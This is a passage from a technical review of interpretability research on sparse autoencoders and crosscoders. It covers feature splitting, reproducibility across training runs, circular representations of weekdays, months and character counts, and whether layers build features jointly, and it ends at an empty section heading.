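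The same experiments suggest that whether a feature gets latents depends heavily on the length of its vector. One attention head uses both the repeated name (John) and the other name (Mary), and removing either has about the same effect on the answer. The vectors for the repeated name are slightly shorter. Across a wide range of settings, with up to 8,192 latents, SAEs often learned a latent for every possible other name, but never more than 22 latents for the roughly 200 possible repeated names. When Makelov and colleagues shortened the longer vectors, the SAEs learned more latents for the repeated name.

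### Canonical units

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) ask whether any dictionary width gives the correct set of units. They call a set canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (it leaves nothing out) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into simpler ones).

Leask and colleagues tested completeness with stitching, a method that adds latents from one SAE to another and checks whether the reconstruction improves. They trained eight dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents. When they compared two widths, they called a latent in the wider dictionary novel if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the narrower one. Adding a novel latent to the narrower dictionary usually reduced the error. Adding any other latent usually increased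 it because the reconstruction then included the same information twice, so those latents had to replace similar ones.

Of the 1,536 latents in the larger dictionary, 657 were novel compared with the 768-latent dictionary. One responds to "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the novel latents to the smaller dictionary reduced its squared error by almost 10%. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the error by about 18%, so new information accounts for roughly half of the gain. The rest presumably comes from finer or recombined versions of what the smaller dictionary already had. Swapping in these versions almost always lowered the number of active latents.

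Narrow dictionaries therefore miss information, as expected if the network has finer features. But some latents in the wider dictionary resembled several latents in the narrower one, and splitting a single latent wouldn't produce that. Leask and colleagues explain it with coloured shapes. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes along perpendicular directions. A dictionary with six latents can give each colour and each shape its own latent. A blue square then activates two latents, with an L1 penalty of 2 if each has value 1. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for every combination, so a blue square activates a single latent with value $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. The reconstruction is the same, but the penalty is lower. Unlike absorption, this merging happens even if colour and shape are independent.

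If wide dictionaries contain many such combinations, it should be possible to decompose them into simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of one of their GPT-2 dictionaries instead of on activations. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents, used about four of them to reconstruct each direction, and explained 55% of the variance in the directions. It decomposed the direction for Albert Einstein into latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It decomposed the direction for rugby into latents for sport, Ireland and words starting with R.

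GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, correctly chose the original latent from five candidates 73% of the time when given descriptions of the parts, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also closely resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of about the same width, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries recombine what narrow ones contain.

Stitching measures reconstruction error and the meta-SAE receives only decoder weights, so neither involves the network's behaviour. If Braun and colleagues are right about their Einstein example, Einstein's direction would overlap with the direction for science even if the network treated him as a single unit. The 45% of the variance that the meta-SAE doesn't explain could distinguish Einstein from other famous German scientists. Leask and colleagues say they don't know whether canonical units exist, and they advise trying several widths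 and keeping the one that suits the task.

### What the lowest loss requires

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) works out which latents can exist together at a minimum of the L1 loss, without assuming anything about where the activations come from. The theory covers an idealised dictionary that gives each activation the best possible code, which a ReLU encoder may not be able to compute.

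At a minimum, no small change to the latents' activations can lower the loss. For two latents $i$ and $j$ that are each inactive on some inputs, this requires

$$1 - \frac{\max f_j}{\bar{f}_j} \;\le\; \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; 1 - \frac{\min f_j}{\bar{f}_j}$$

Here $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between the decoder directions of latents $i$ and $j$, and $\bar{f}_j$ is the average activation of latent $j$ over all inputs. The maximum and minimum cover only the inputs on which latent $i$ is inactive. The same condition must hold with $i$ and $j$ swapped. In a larger dictionary, a similar condition applies to all the angles jointly.

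Independent, sparse latents easily meet the condition. If latent $j$ has value 1 on a tenth of all inputs, regardless of latent $i$'s value, the limits are $1 - 1/0.1 = -9$ and 1, which allow any angle.

Let latent $i$ stand for "dog" and latent $j$ for "labrador". The labrador latent is never active when the dog latent is inactive, so its maximum and minimum on those inputs are both 0. The condition becomes $\cos\theta_{ij} = 1$, so the two latents must point in the same direction, making them duplicates. At any other angle, training can lower the loss through absorption.

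Once the dog latent is inactive on labradors, the dog and labrador latents are mutually exclusive. They then satisfy the condition at every angle, as long as each is inactive on at least half of all inputs. Replacing "dog" with one latent per breed also gives mutually exclusive latents. On Dorrell's account, splitting and absorption therefore produce the same kind of stable dictionary.

The argument doesn't depend on how the network represents dogs. Even if the network has one feature for "dog" and another for "labrador", a fully trained L1 dictionary can't keep both. So when a general latent disappears from a wider dictionary, that is very weak evidence that the network has no general feature.

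The theory also predicts that splitting continues as dictionaries widen. The argument about the blue square applies to any input that activates two latents pointing in different directions. Dorrell shows that with enough latents, loss is lowest when each ray of data has its own latent. A ray is a set of activations that lie in the same direction from the decoder's constant vector. Splitting stops sooner only if every remaining error is below a limit set by the sparsity weight. The same incentive leads to tiling when the data form a circle.

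These results are specific to the L1 loss. A TopK dictionary has no penalty for activating a second latent, as long as the total stays within k. That may be why general latents could return in the very wide TopK dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, which also allowed more active latents.

One form of splitting, into pairs of latents pointing in opposite directions, comes from the dictionary's rule against negative activations. Dorrell proves that if the data vary along a single line, the best dictionary needs only one latent when the value is at its minimum on more than half of the inputs. Otherwise, it has two latents pointing in opposite directions. As Dorrell notes, Sun and colleagues had already found such pairs in dictionaries for Gemma 2, among latents active on 10% to 50% of inputs. The pairs disappeared when Sun and colleagues switched to an activation function that allows negative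 values, even though the network hadn't changed.

Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an L1 dictionary for GPT-2 small to see whether real dictionaries satisfy the pairwise condition. No pair violated it on the kind of text used in training, but some did on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active every time a grammatical latent for "as" or "like" was. The test is easy to pass, though, because a pair of rarely active latents fails only if one of them activates very little without the other. The result means that the dictionary contained no strict hierarchies on its usual data, as the theory predicts, but it doesn't show that training reached the lowest possible loss.

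### What repeated training reveals

If the network determines the latents, retraining a dictionary from a different random start should give the same ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2. Each had 16,384 latents and received the same activations in the same order, so only the starting weights differed. On average, a latent had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in about 75% of the other 95 dictionaries.

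They call a latent stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Few latents fell in the middle of the range. The shares depended strongly on the sparsity rule:

| Dictionary | Active latents | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
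| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |

This helps reconcile earlier results. Leask and colleagues found matches for 94% of latents between two dictionaries of the same width, but those were narrow L1 dictionaries. The dictionaries of Peng and colleagues, which were less reproducible, were much wider and used TopK.

The L1 dictionaries are the most reproducible, but the case that the loss causes splitting is also strongest for L1. A latent that appears in every run may therefore still be an artefact, because every run minimises the same loss. Reproducibility suggests that the choice of basis isn't arbitrary, but it can't distinguish a finer feature from a fragment that the loss consistently splits off from a larger one.

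The unstable latents matter less to the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable ones four times as large, to compensate for unstable latents being active less often. Removing the stable latents still damaged the reconstruction and the model's next-token predictions far more. Unstable latents mostly respond to surface patterns such as word fragments and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the automatic descriptions of unstable latents and 11.3% of those of stable ones.

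Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in other runs, but the subspace they span does. The main directions of one run's unstable latents accounted for the unstable latents in other runs almost as well as for its own. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different runs often produce different bases for the same region of activation space.

A test on synthetic data in 32 dimensions showed that this can happen. Of the 100 true directions, 80 were spread through the whole space and 20 lay in a single plane. Across runs, the dictionaries recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but latents for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time, even though those directions were also real. So even where dictionary training results in an arbitrary basis, the network may still have preferred directions.

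The shared subspace in GPT-2 is also much bigger than a plane. By the measure Gerasimov and colleagues use, the unstable latents fill about 60% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or more than 450, compared with 80% for stable ones. A subspace that large could contain hundreds of separate planes or hundreds of badly fitted single directions, and we can't tell which from its reproducibility. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that every unstable latent arises from a choice of basis.

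Longer training reduces the unstable share, but that share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens. But stability does depend on what the network has learned. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of dictionary on a GPT-2 with random weights, the stable share fell sharply, even though many latents still received convincing automatic descriptions.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, varied the amount of training data instead of the random start. They compared dictionaries trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. They counted a latent as recovered only if its encoder and decoder directions both matched the same latent in the reference with a similarity above 0.7. For Gemma-2-2B, the share of recovered latents was:

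| Dictionary | 5 million tokens | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 28.4% | 41.1% | 47.3% |
| BatchTopK | 2.2% | 16.9% | 28.9% |

Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million tokens and closer at 25 million. Two dictionaries can therefore rebuild activations about equally well with mostly different latents, so good reconstruction is not a reliable sign that the latents are the right ones. The match percentages may even be too high, because in two of Ghosh and colleagues' three example pairs, the latent has the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs shared their starting weights.

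Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, as the dataset grows, a dictionary trained on a fixed fraction of it converges to the same latents as one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training finds the lowest loss and that all dictionaries with the lowest loss have the same directions. The second assumption fails if several bases are equally good. Even if it holds, the theorem guarantees only that the two dictionaries match, so both could contain a latent for a combination such as blue squares.

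### Testing what the pieces do

All three causes have some support. Wide dictionaries pick up information that narrow ones miss, and this accounts for about half of the improvement between the only two widths for which the figures allow an estimate. An arbitrary choice of basis could explain the unstable latents, which are about a tenth of a typical TopK dictionary and almost none of an L1 dictionary. The loss explains why general latents disappear and independent features merge, and it would have these effects whatever the network's own features were.

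The network probably doesn't cause much of the splitting, since it largely went away when Peng and colleagues allowed more active latents, and VPD used about the same number of subcomponents when more were available. But in GPT-2, the share of unstable latents more than doubled when TopK dictionaries went from 32 to 80 active latents, so relaxing the sparsity limit may replace splitting with instability.

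The field lacks a causal test of whether split latents play different roles in the network. Shi and colleagues looked for a study showing that the ten latents in GPT-2 small do, and found none. Researchers have often removed single latents and measured the effect, but that shows only that a latent's contribution matters, not that the network distinguishes it from a neighbouring latent's.

Such a test could start with the base64 latents of Bricken and colleagues. On text where the latent for digits is active, a researcher would replace its contribution with an equally large one along the direction of the latent for letters. The network's predictions should shift toward letters if it has separate features for the two, and stay about the same if the loss merely split one base64 feature. If the latents are an arbitrary basis, making the same change within the shared subspace using latents from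 a second training run should work equally well. Because the directions differ, the output will likely change somewhat in any case, so the researcher would have to state in advance which tokens should become more likely and compare the result with an equally large change in a random direction.

The ten latents in GPT-2 small would be an even better place to start, because they can be compared with the hand-built vectors. If one of those vectors can replace each of the ten latents without changing the model's other predictions, the latents are pieces of a single feature. If the replacement fails on particular groups of prompts, those groups would indicate what finer distinction the model is making.

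## Whether a circle in the activations is one feature or several

A dictionary that divides a circle of weekdays among seven latents breaks up a feature only if the network uses the circle as a single feature. The network might instead have a separate feature for each day, with directions that happen to form a circle. Both accounts predict the same plot of the activations, so choosing between them requires a definition of "one feature" and experiments that test more than the shape of the activations.

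### Irreducible features

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of its coordinates makes it separable or a mixture. A feature is separable if its coordinates divide into two statistically independent parts, as latitude and longitude roughly do. It is a mixture if it combines parts that are never active together, at least one of which has fewer dimensions than the whole. A set of dog breeds is a mixture, for example, if each breed has its own direction perpendicular to the others.

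Real activations rarely fit either description exactly, so they use two scores. The separability index is the mutual information between the two parts, which measures how much one reveals about the other, at the rotation that makes it smallest. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band:

$$M = \max_{\mathbf{v},\,c}\ P\big(|u| < 0.1\,u_{\mathrm{rms}}\big), \qquad u = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{f} + c$$

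Here $\mathbf{f}$ is the feature's vector, and $\mathbf{v}$ and $c$ set the band's direction and position. The number $u$ measures how far a point lies from the middle of the band, and $u_{\mathrm{rms}}$ is the root mean square of $u$ over all points. An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

For example, seven equally common days could lie at the corners of a regular heptagon. Knowing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other, so the coordinates are far from independent at any rotation. A narrow band can contain at most two of the seven corners, which gives a mixture index of 2/7, or about 0.29. If each day had its own perpendicular direction instead, a band around zero on Monday's direction would contain the other six days, giving an index of 6/7, or about 0.86.

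To find candidates, Engels and colleagues sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 into 1,000 clusters with similar decoder directions. They then rebuilt activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the results. Three clusters formed clear circles, for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on a combination of the two scores, but the months cluster ranked 105th when the scores were combined differently. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first component corresponded to intensity. The full shape is therefore closer to a cone, which agrees with Olah's condition that each meaning has its own ray.

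An inspection of about 2,000 clusters in Mistral 7B again found circles for the days of the week and the months, but no other obvious cases. It is unclear whether such features are rare or the method misses most of them.

### Calendar arithmetic and patching

A circle would be convenient for calendar arithmetic, since adding two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn. Engels and colleagues gave three models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The last row of the table gives the expected score for random guessing.

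| Model | Correct on days, of 49 | Correct on months, of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has clean circles in its activations but does no better than guessing on the calculation task, so a circle is not evidence that the model can calculate with it. GPT-2 may still use its circles for something else.

For Mistral and Llama, the researchers tested whether the circle affects the model's answer. They trained a linear probe to map the activation at the day's token to a point on a circle, $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7,\ \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$, where $\alpha$ is the number of the day. To change Monday to Friday, they edited the activation so that the probe's output was Friday's point, and set the part of the activation outside the probe's plane to its average over all prompts. They then measured how much the model's preference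 shifted from the original answer to the one that would be correct for Friday.

In the early layers, this worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation with one from a Friday prompt. It usually worked better than replacing the five largest principal components. The effect faded at around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

The plane that clustering found in Mistral's layer 8 also worked, with an average effect of 2.01 compared with 2.58 for the fitted probe. When the researchers applied both to layer 6, the clustered plane had an effect of 2.32 and the layer 8 probe had almost none. The dictionary had evidently found a plane that the model uses in more than one layer.

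They also moved the activation to points inside and outside the circle, and concluded from Mistral's answers that it encodes the day in the angle. But the model was choosing among seven day names, so its answers would divide the plane into sectors even if the network had a separate direction for each day and picked the one nearest the activation. These experiments establish that Mistral and Llama use this plane to determine the day, but not that the plane is a single feature in either model.

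Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is purely statistical. They considered a definition based on interventions, under which a subspace is reducible if the network can process its parts separately and still get the same result. They decided against it because it requires a particular set of prompts, which rules out an automatic search.

### How compression can produce a ring

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, show that a ring can arise from ordinary one-dimensional features. They trained a small autoencoder on lists of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage from Wikipedia. The true features are therefore known, since each is a word that is either present or absent. The autoencoder compresses the list into $m$ dimensions and rebuilds the value $f_i$ of word $i$ as

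$$\hat{f}_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\|\mathbf{w}_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j \ne i} (\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{w}_j)\, f_j + b_i\Big)$$

where $\mathbf{w}_i$ is the word's direction. The sum over other words is interference. If the words are unrelated, interference is noise, and it helps to keep their directions nearly perpendicular. But if "December" often appears with "Christmas", an overlap between their directions helps to rebuild both.

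Months that are close in the calendar tend to appear in the same passages. To see why this produces a ring, take six features spaced evenly around the year, and let the correlation between features $i$ and $j$ be $\cos(60^\circ(i-j))$:

$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -1 & -0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 & -1 \\ -1 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -1 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & -0.5 & -1 & -0.5 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

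Neighbouring features have a correlation of 0.5 and opposite features have a correlation of −1. Since $\cos(a-b) = \cos a \cos b + \sin a \sin b$, every correlation is the dot product of two points on a unit circle. The six features therefore vary in only two dimensions, and the best linear code with $m = 2$ places their directions at the corners of a hexagon.

Most of the reconstruction then comes from interference between features. If the features have the values 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5 and 0.5 relative to their averages, the first feature supplies a third of its own reconstructed value, because each direction in this code has a squared length of 1/3. The other five features supply the rest. If the correlations between different features were half as strong, the hexagon would still be the best two-dimensional code, but it would keep only two thirds of the variance.

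The real data behave similarly. Principal component analysis places the twelve month words in a circle without using any network. The directions that a 1,000-dimensional autoencoder learned for the months form the same circle, and a linear decoder recovers the months from them with an $R^2$ of 0.98.

On this account, the ring results from having too few dimensions. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders on twelve synthetic features with a cyclic correlation pattern. With fewer than six dimensions, the feature directions formed a ring. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and the ReLU removed the negative interference. With twelve, each feature had its own perpendicular direction and the ring disappeared. Similarly, the networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gave correlated features perpendicular directions when there were enough dimensions, placed them close together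 when there were fewer, and kept only their main shared component when there were fewer still.

The statistical tests for irreducibility can't rule out this account. The heptagon in the earlier example gets the same scores whether it represents one cyclic feature or seven compressed ones, because no rotation of a plane can make seven directions perpendicular. Prieto and colleagues therefore argue that circles aren't necessarily evidence against one-dimensional features.

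However, they have shown only that compression is sufficient to produce a ring, so the circles in Mistral could have another origin. Their autoencoder rebuilds lists of words instead of predicting text. The ring also appeared in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to report which words had occurred so far, which also means recovering words.

Prieto and colleagues themselves describe circles that compression can't explain. They trained a network to add numbers modulo 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once, so the data contained no correlations. The numbers still formed circles, because the network calculated with their sines and cosines. Keeping only the directions for those values left the network 94% accurate, while removing them reduced its accuracy to 3%. A network that had to give the compass direction from one American city to another also learned a map. These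 networks store quantities in their activations, whereas the autoencoder stores whether words are present.

Such quantities don't meet Olah's scaling condition, because doubling a cosine gives a different cosine or an impossible value, not a stronger version of the same cosine.

The proposed test for telling the two kinds of circle apart is whether the arrangement follows the pattern of co-occurrence in the data. This works for the toy networks but doesn't settle the case of weekdays in a language model, because the names of neighbouring days tend to occur together and calculating with them can also help the model predict text.

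### Counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies a quantity that Claude 3.5 Haiku has to calculate for itself, the number of characters in the current line. The model needs this count to predict line breaks when it continues a text with a fixed line width, but it receives tokens, which vary in length. In one prompt, the limit is 50 characters, the line has reached 42, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs ten characters, including the space before it and the full stop after it, so the model should start a new line.

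The researchers found ten latents that respond to overlapping ranges of the count, with wider ranges for higher counts. They then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay on a smooth, twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. For most counts, two latents were active, and interpolating between them closely reproduced the curve.

Removing these six dimensions substantially harmed the model's predictions only when the next token was a line break. In the aluminium prompt, the researchers also subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the one for another count. Making this substitution only within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

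To see how close the line is to its limit, the model compares the count with the width of earlier lines. Certain attention heads do this by shifting one curve relative to the other. A circle gives a simplified version. If $\theta_i$ is the angle for a count of $i$, $\theta_k$ is the angle for a line width of $k$ and the head rotates the first by $\delta$, their dot product is

$$\cos(\theta_i + \delta - \theta_k)$$

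The dot product is largest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, wherever on the circle the two values are. If the counts lay along a straight line instead, a linear map could only stretch them, and the dot product would be proportional to $i \times k$. It would keep growing as either value grew, so it would have no peak near the end of the line of text. A straight line would also need very long vectors to keep 150 counts far enough apart.

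In Haiku, vectors for counts and widths have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25 before the head's transformation. Afterward, the similarity is close to 1 for pairs in which the width is slightly larger than the count. The same head works for all line widths. Several heads use different offsets, because one head alone can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17.

Gurnee and colleagues regard the latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same thing. One can specify a count by which latents are active and how strongly, or by a position on the curve. Likewise, one can describe the attention head as many connections between latents or as a single shift. They think both descriptions are true, but that using only the latents makes the explanation needlessly complicated, which they call a "complexity tax".

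But the curve was hard to find without the latents. A first attempt with probes failed because the researchers hadn't yet learned to distinguish the current count from the line width. They also point out that the curve is much easier to draw for a known number than for a concept nobody knows how to measure.

### Values between the named ones

A circle is more plausibly a single feature if the points between its named values also mean something. In the data of Engels and colleagues, the days of the week mostly form seven clusters with nothing in between. To look for intermediate values, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and the activations moved towards Sunday and Tuesday respectively. In Mistral's dictionary, "winter" also fell between December and January.

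Intermediate points are weaker evidence for a single feature than they seem, because separate features can produce them too. A strong Monday feature and a weak Tuesday feature add up to a vector between the two directions. "Winter" could likewise have its own direction, which lies between those of two months because it often appears with both.

Activations from ordinary text also seem to leave the gaps between weekdays empty. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) examined activations from web text excerpts ending in a weekday. The preceding words mostly moved all seven days together, without rotating any of them towards its neighbours. With that shared movement subtracted, the scatter within each day was 0.23 times the ring's radius. On a regular heptagon, the midpoint between neighbouring days is about 0.43 radii from each, so most points stay well short of it.

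Character counts meet this criterion much better, since the 150 values form a smooth curve and neighbouring counts have similar vectors. The temperature curve in Llama also meets it much better, where steering to points between the measured averages changed the predicted words in the expected order.

### Operations on the whole curve

The best evidence that a network treats a curve as one object is an operation that applies to all of its points. The character-counting heads perform such an operation, because the same weights shift the whole curve. Gurnee and colleagues note that no linear map would slide most strongly curved shapes along themselves. But a linear map can do this to a ring produced by compression. For example, rotating the hexagon in the earlier example by 60 degrees takes each feature to the next. A shape that permits the operation is therefore not enough evidence unless the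 network also performs it.

Engels and colleagues thought Mistral might perform such a rotation on calendar problems. After they removed the parts of the activations that the starting day and the number of days explained separately, the remainder formed a clear circle of answers.

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports a different procedure in Llama-3.1-8B. To find the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It uses the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. These neurons use a periodic representation, but for base-10 numbers rather than months. The answer returns to a circle of months only in late layers, so a circle of answers doesn't show that the model calculated by rotating one. Mistral could still work differently, but in this Llama model the circle of months fails the criterion on a task that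 seemed to need it.

### Preferred directions

If a circle consists of several features, a few directions in its plane should matter more in the network's computation than the rest, whereas if it is one feature, any pair of axes should describe it equally well. Engels and colleagues trained dictionaries on points spread evenly around an artificial circle and found that the latents also spread out around it, with no natural choice of directions. Weekdays in natural text, by contrast, gather around seven points. Seven separate features would produce this pattern, but so would one feature with seven possible values.

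The results for character counts are less expected. Dictionaries of three widths learned latents with very similar ranges, so Gurnee and colleagues call this division of the curve canonical. They suggest that the latents spread out from a fixed point at the start of the line, where the count is near zero. They also take the result as evidence that the dictionaries don't keep adding narrower tiles, a problem Michaud and colleagues had feared. However, some splitting did occur, as several latents covered the same range of counts but responded most strongly at different line widths.

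Finding the same latents in each dictionary doesn't imply that those directions are special to the network. The dictionaries were trained with the same objective on the same curve, which has a definite beginning, and that may be enough to produce the same tiles each time. A better test would be to look for neurons or heads that respond differently to the centre of a tile than to its edges.

### Fact or description

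The disagreement is partly about wording. Seven directions in a plane and one plane with seven permitted points can describe the same vectors, and no measurement of those vectors could favour one description. But there is also a factual question about how the network uses the vectors. It may have separate connections for each value, or it may apply one operation to all of them.

For character counts, we can answer that question by looking at the attention heads, which shift the whole curve. Ten latents and one curve are then two descriptions of the same thing, and the curve is the shorter one. The modular-addition network is a similar case.

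For weekdays and months, the factual question is still open. Patching shows that two models read the day or month from a plane, but this fits either account. The empty gaps in natural text and Llama's use of ordinary addition count somewhat against a single cyclic feature. To support one, researchers would need to find weights that move every day around the ring by the same amount, as Haiku's attention heads do for character counts.

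## Whether layers build features jointly or pass them on

When a crosscoder latent has long decoder vectors in several layers, they show where a feature is present, but not which layers computed it. The layers may build the feature jointly, each computing part of it from the same inputs, which is cross-layer superposition. Or one layer may build the whole feature, and later layers may amplify it or pass it on in a different direction, as the drifting directions in the 2024 crosscoder suggest.

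### An experiment that would separate them

Suppose the MLPs at layers 5 and 6 both write to a feature. In every row of the table, the feature's vector in the residual stream has length 1 after layer 5 and length 2 after layer 6, so a crosscoder would learn the same decoder lengths for each row. The last column shows what layer 6 would write if a researcher hid layer 5's output from layer 6 but left it in the residual stream for everything else.

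| Situation | Layer 5 writes | Layer 6 writes | Layer 6 writes after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint construction | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Amplification | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | nothing |
| Change of direction | (1, 0) | (−1, 2) | nothing |

Layer 6 still writes its part only under joint construction. The directions distinguish the last row here, but they aren't reliable in general, because two layers that build a feature jointly could write in different directions. In a real network, layer 6 might do some of each, and the cut would remove only part of what it writes.

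Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, call this kind of cut the cleanest causal test of cross-layer superposition. They want to rule out a fourth possibility, a multi-step circuit, in which layer 5 computes one feature and layer 6 uses it to compute a different one. As a shortcut, they suggest treating nearly perpendicular output directions in the two layers as unambiguous evidence of separate steps. This seems too strong, since in the 2024 crosscoder, MLPs often preserved a feature's meaning while changing its direction. A researcher would also have to check whether the two directions are active on the same inputs.

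### How many layers a latent depends on

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, measured how many layers a crosscoder latent actually relies on. They define the coherence of latent $i$ as

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_\ell s_i^\ell}{\max_\ell s_i^\ell}$$

where $s_i^\ell$ is the latent's dependence on layer $\ell$. Coherence is 1 if the latent depends on one layer only, and equals the number of layers if it depends on all of them equally. For norm coherence, $s_i^\ell$ is the length of the decoder vector in that layer. For functional coherence, it is the average relative change in the latent's activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of that layer's activations. If removing one layer changes the activation by 80% and removing any of seven others changes it by 10%, the functional coherence is 1.5/0.8, or about 1.9.

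Researchers trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at eight adjacent middle layers of GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia-410M, the standard crosscoder's average norm coherence was above 7 out of 8, but its functional coherence was only about 2.

The gap arises because a feature that stays in the residual stream is visible at all eight layers. The encoder can read it from whichever layer it is clearest in, but the decoder must write it at all eight to rebuild them. Decoder lengths therefore reflect where a feature is present, which is the same in all three rows of the table above. The gap might be smaller in the 2024 crosscoder, whose loss penalised decoder length in each layer. The crosscoders of Demou and colleagues limit the number of active latents and have no such penalty.

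### Shared weights and masked layers

Demou and colleagues blame two properties of the standard crosscoder, both of which their fmxcoder changes. The standard crosscoder's weights for different layers are separate parameters with nothing linking them, and its loss does not depend on how many layers a latent reads.

To link the layers, they build all the encoder weights from a shared set of factors, and do the same for the decoder. In the simpler of two versions, the encoder weight from coordinate $j$ of layer $\ell$ to latent $i$ is

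$$w_{j,i}^{\ell} = \sum_{r} A_{jr}\, B_{ir}\, C_{\ell r}$$

Each term $r$ combines a direction in activation space (column $r$ of $A$) with a pattern over layers (column $r$ of $C$), and $B_{ir}$ sets how much latent $i$ uses that combination. All latents share the same patterns, so a training step that improves a pattern affects many latents and layers at once. The main results come from a more flexible factorization, a tensor ring, in which a layer pattern can work differently for different latents. This version had as many parameters as the standard crosscoder, so parameter count doesn't explain the results.

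To discourage reliance on one layer, they set each layer's input to zero with 5% probability during training, independently for each token, but still require the crosscoder to reconstruct every layer. With eight layers, about a third of tokens have at least one layer zeroed. On those tokens, a latent that reads several layers can still activate where one that reads only the missing layer would fail.

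Factorization and masking roughly doubled functional coherence, to about 4, but only when combined. The table gives the average F1 score, in per cent, across six classification tasks in which a single latent is used to identify a class of text.

| Model | Single-layer SAE | Standard crosscoder | Factorized | Factorized and masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
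| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Reconstruction error was also about 25% to 50% lower than the standard crosscoder's, but on Gemma it was still higher than that of single-layer SAEs (2.03 without masking, versus 1.58).

Factorization without masking produced the best classifiers, and its latents still depend on about two layers. So the gain in F1 comes from sharing weights, and making latents depend on more layers reduces it. In a sweep on Pythia-410M, raising the masking probability from 0 to 10% increased functional coherence from about 2 to about 4 and lowered F1 by up to 14 points. Cutting the number of parameters to an eighth worsened reconstruction and F1 but left coherence between 1.5 and 2.1.

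Demou and colleagues also used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent's strongest tokens shared a meaning or only a surface pattern. It found a shared meaning for 1,195 to 3,319 latents per model with factorization and masking, compared with 128 to 405 for the standard crosscoder. In Gemma, a latent for American states and cities had a functional coherence of 6.9, while one for digits had 1.0. Their norm coherences were 6.7 and 5.8, so decoder lengths hardly distinguished them. The shared-meaning counts cover only the version with both changes, so they don't show which change was responsible. Each result also comes from a single training run.

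Functional coherence doesn't reveal joint construction either, because it describes the crosscoder's encoder, not the network's MLPs. If one layer builds a feature and the residual stream carries it through the next seven, masking rewards an encoder that reads all eight copies. The high score for states and cities therefore fits any of the three situations. Telling them apart would require cutting connections inside Gemma, which Demou and colleagues didn't do.

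### Small circuits spread over a large network

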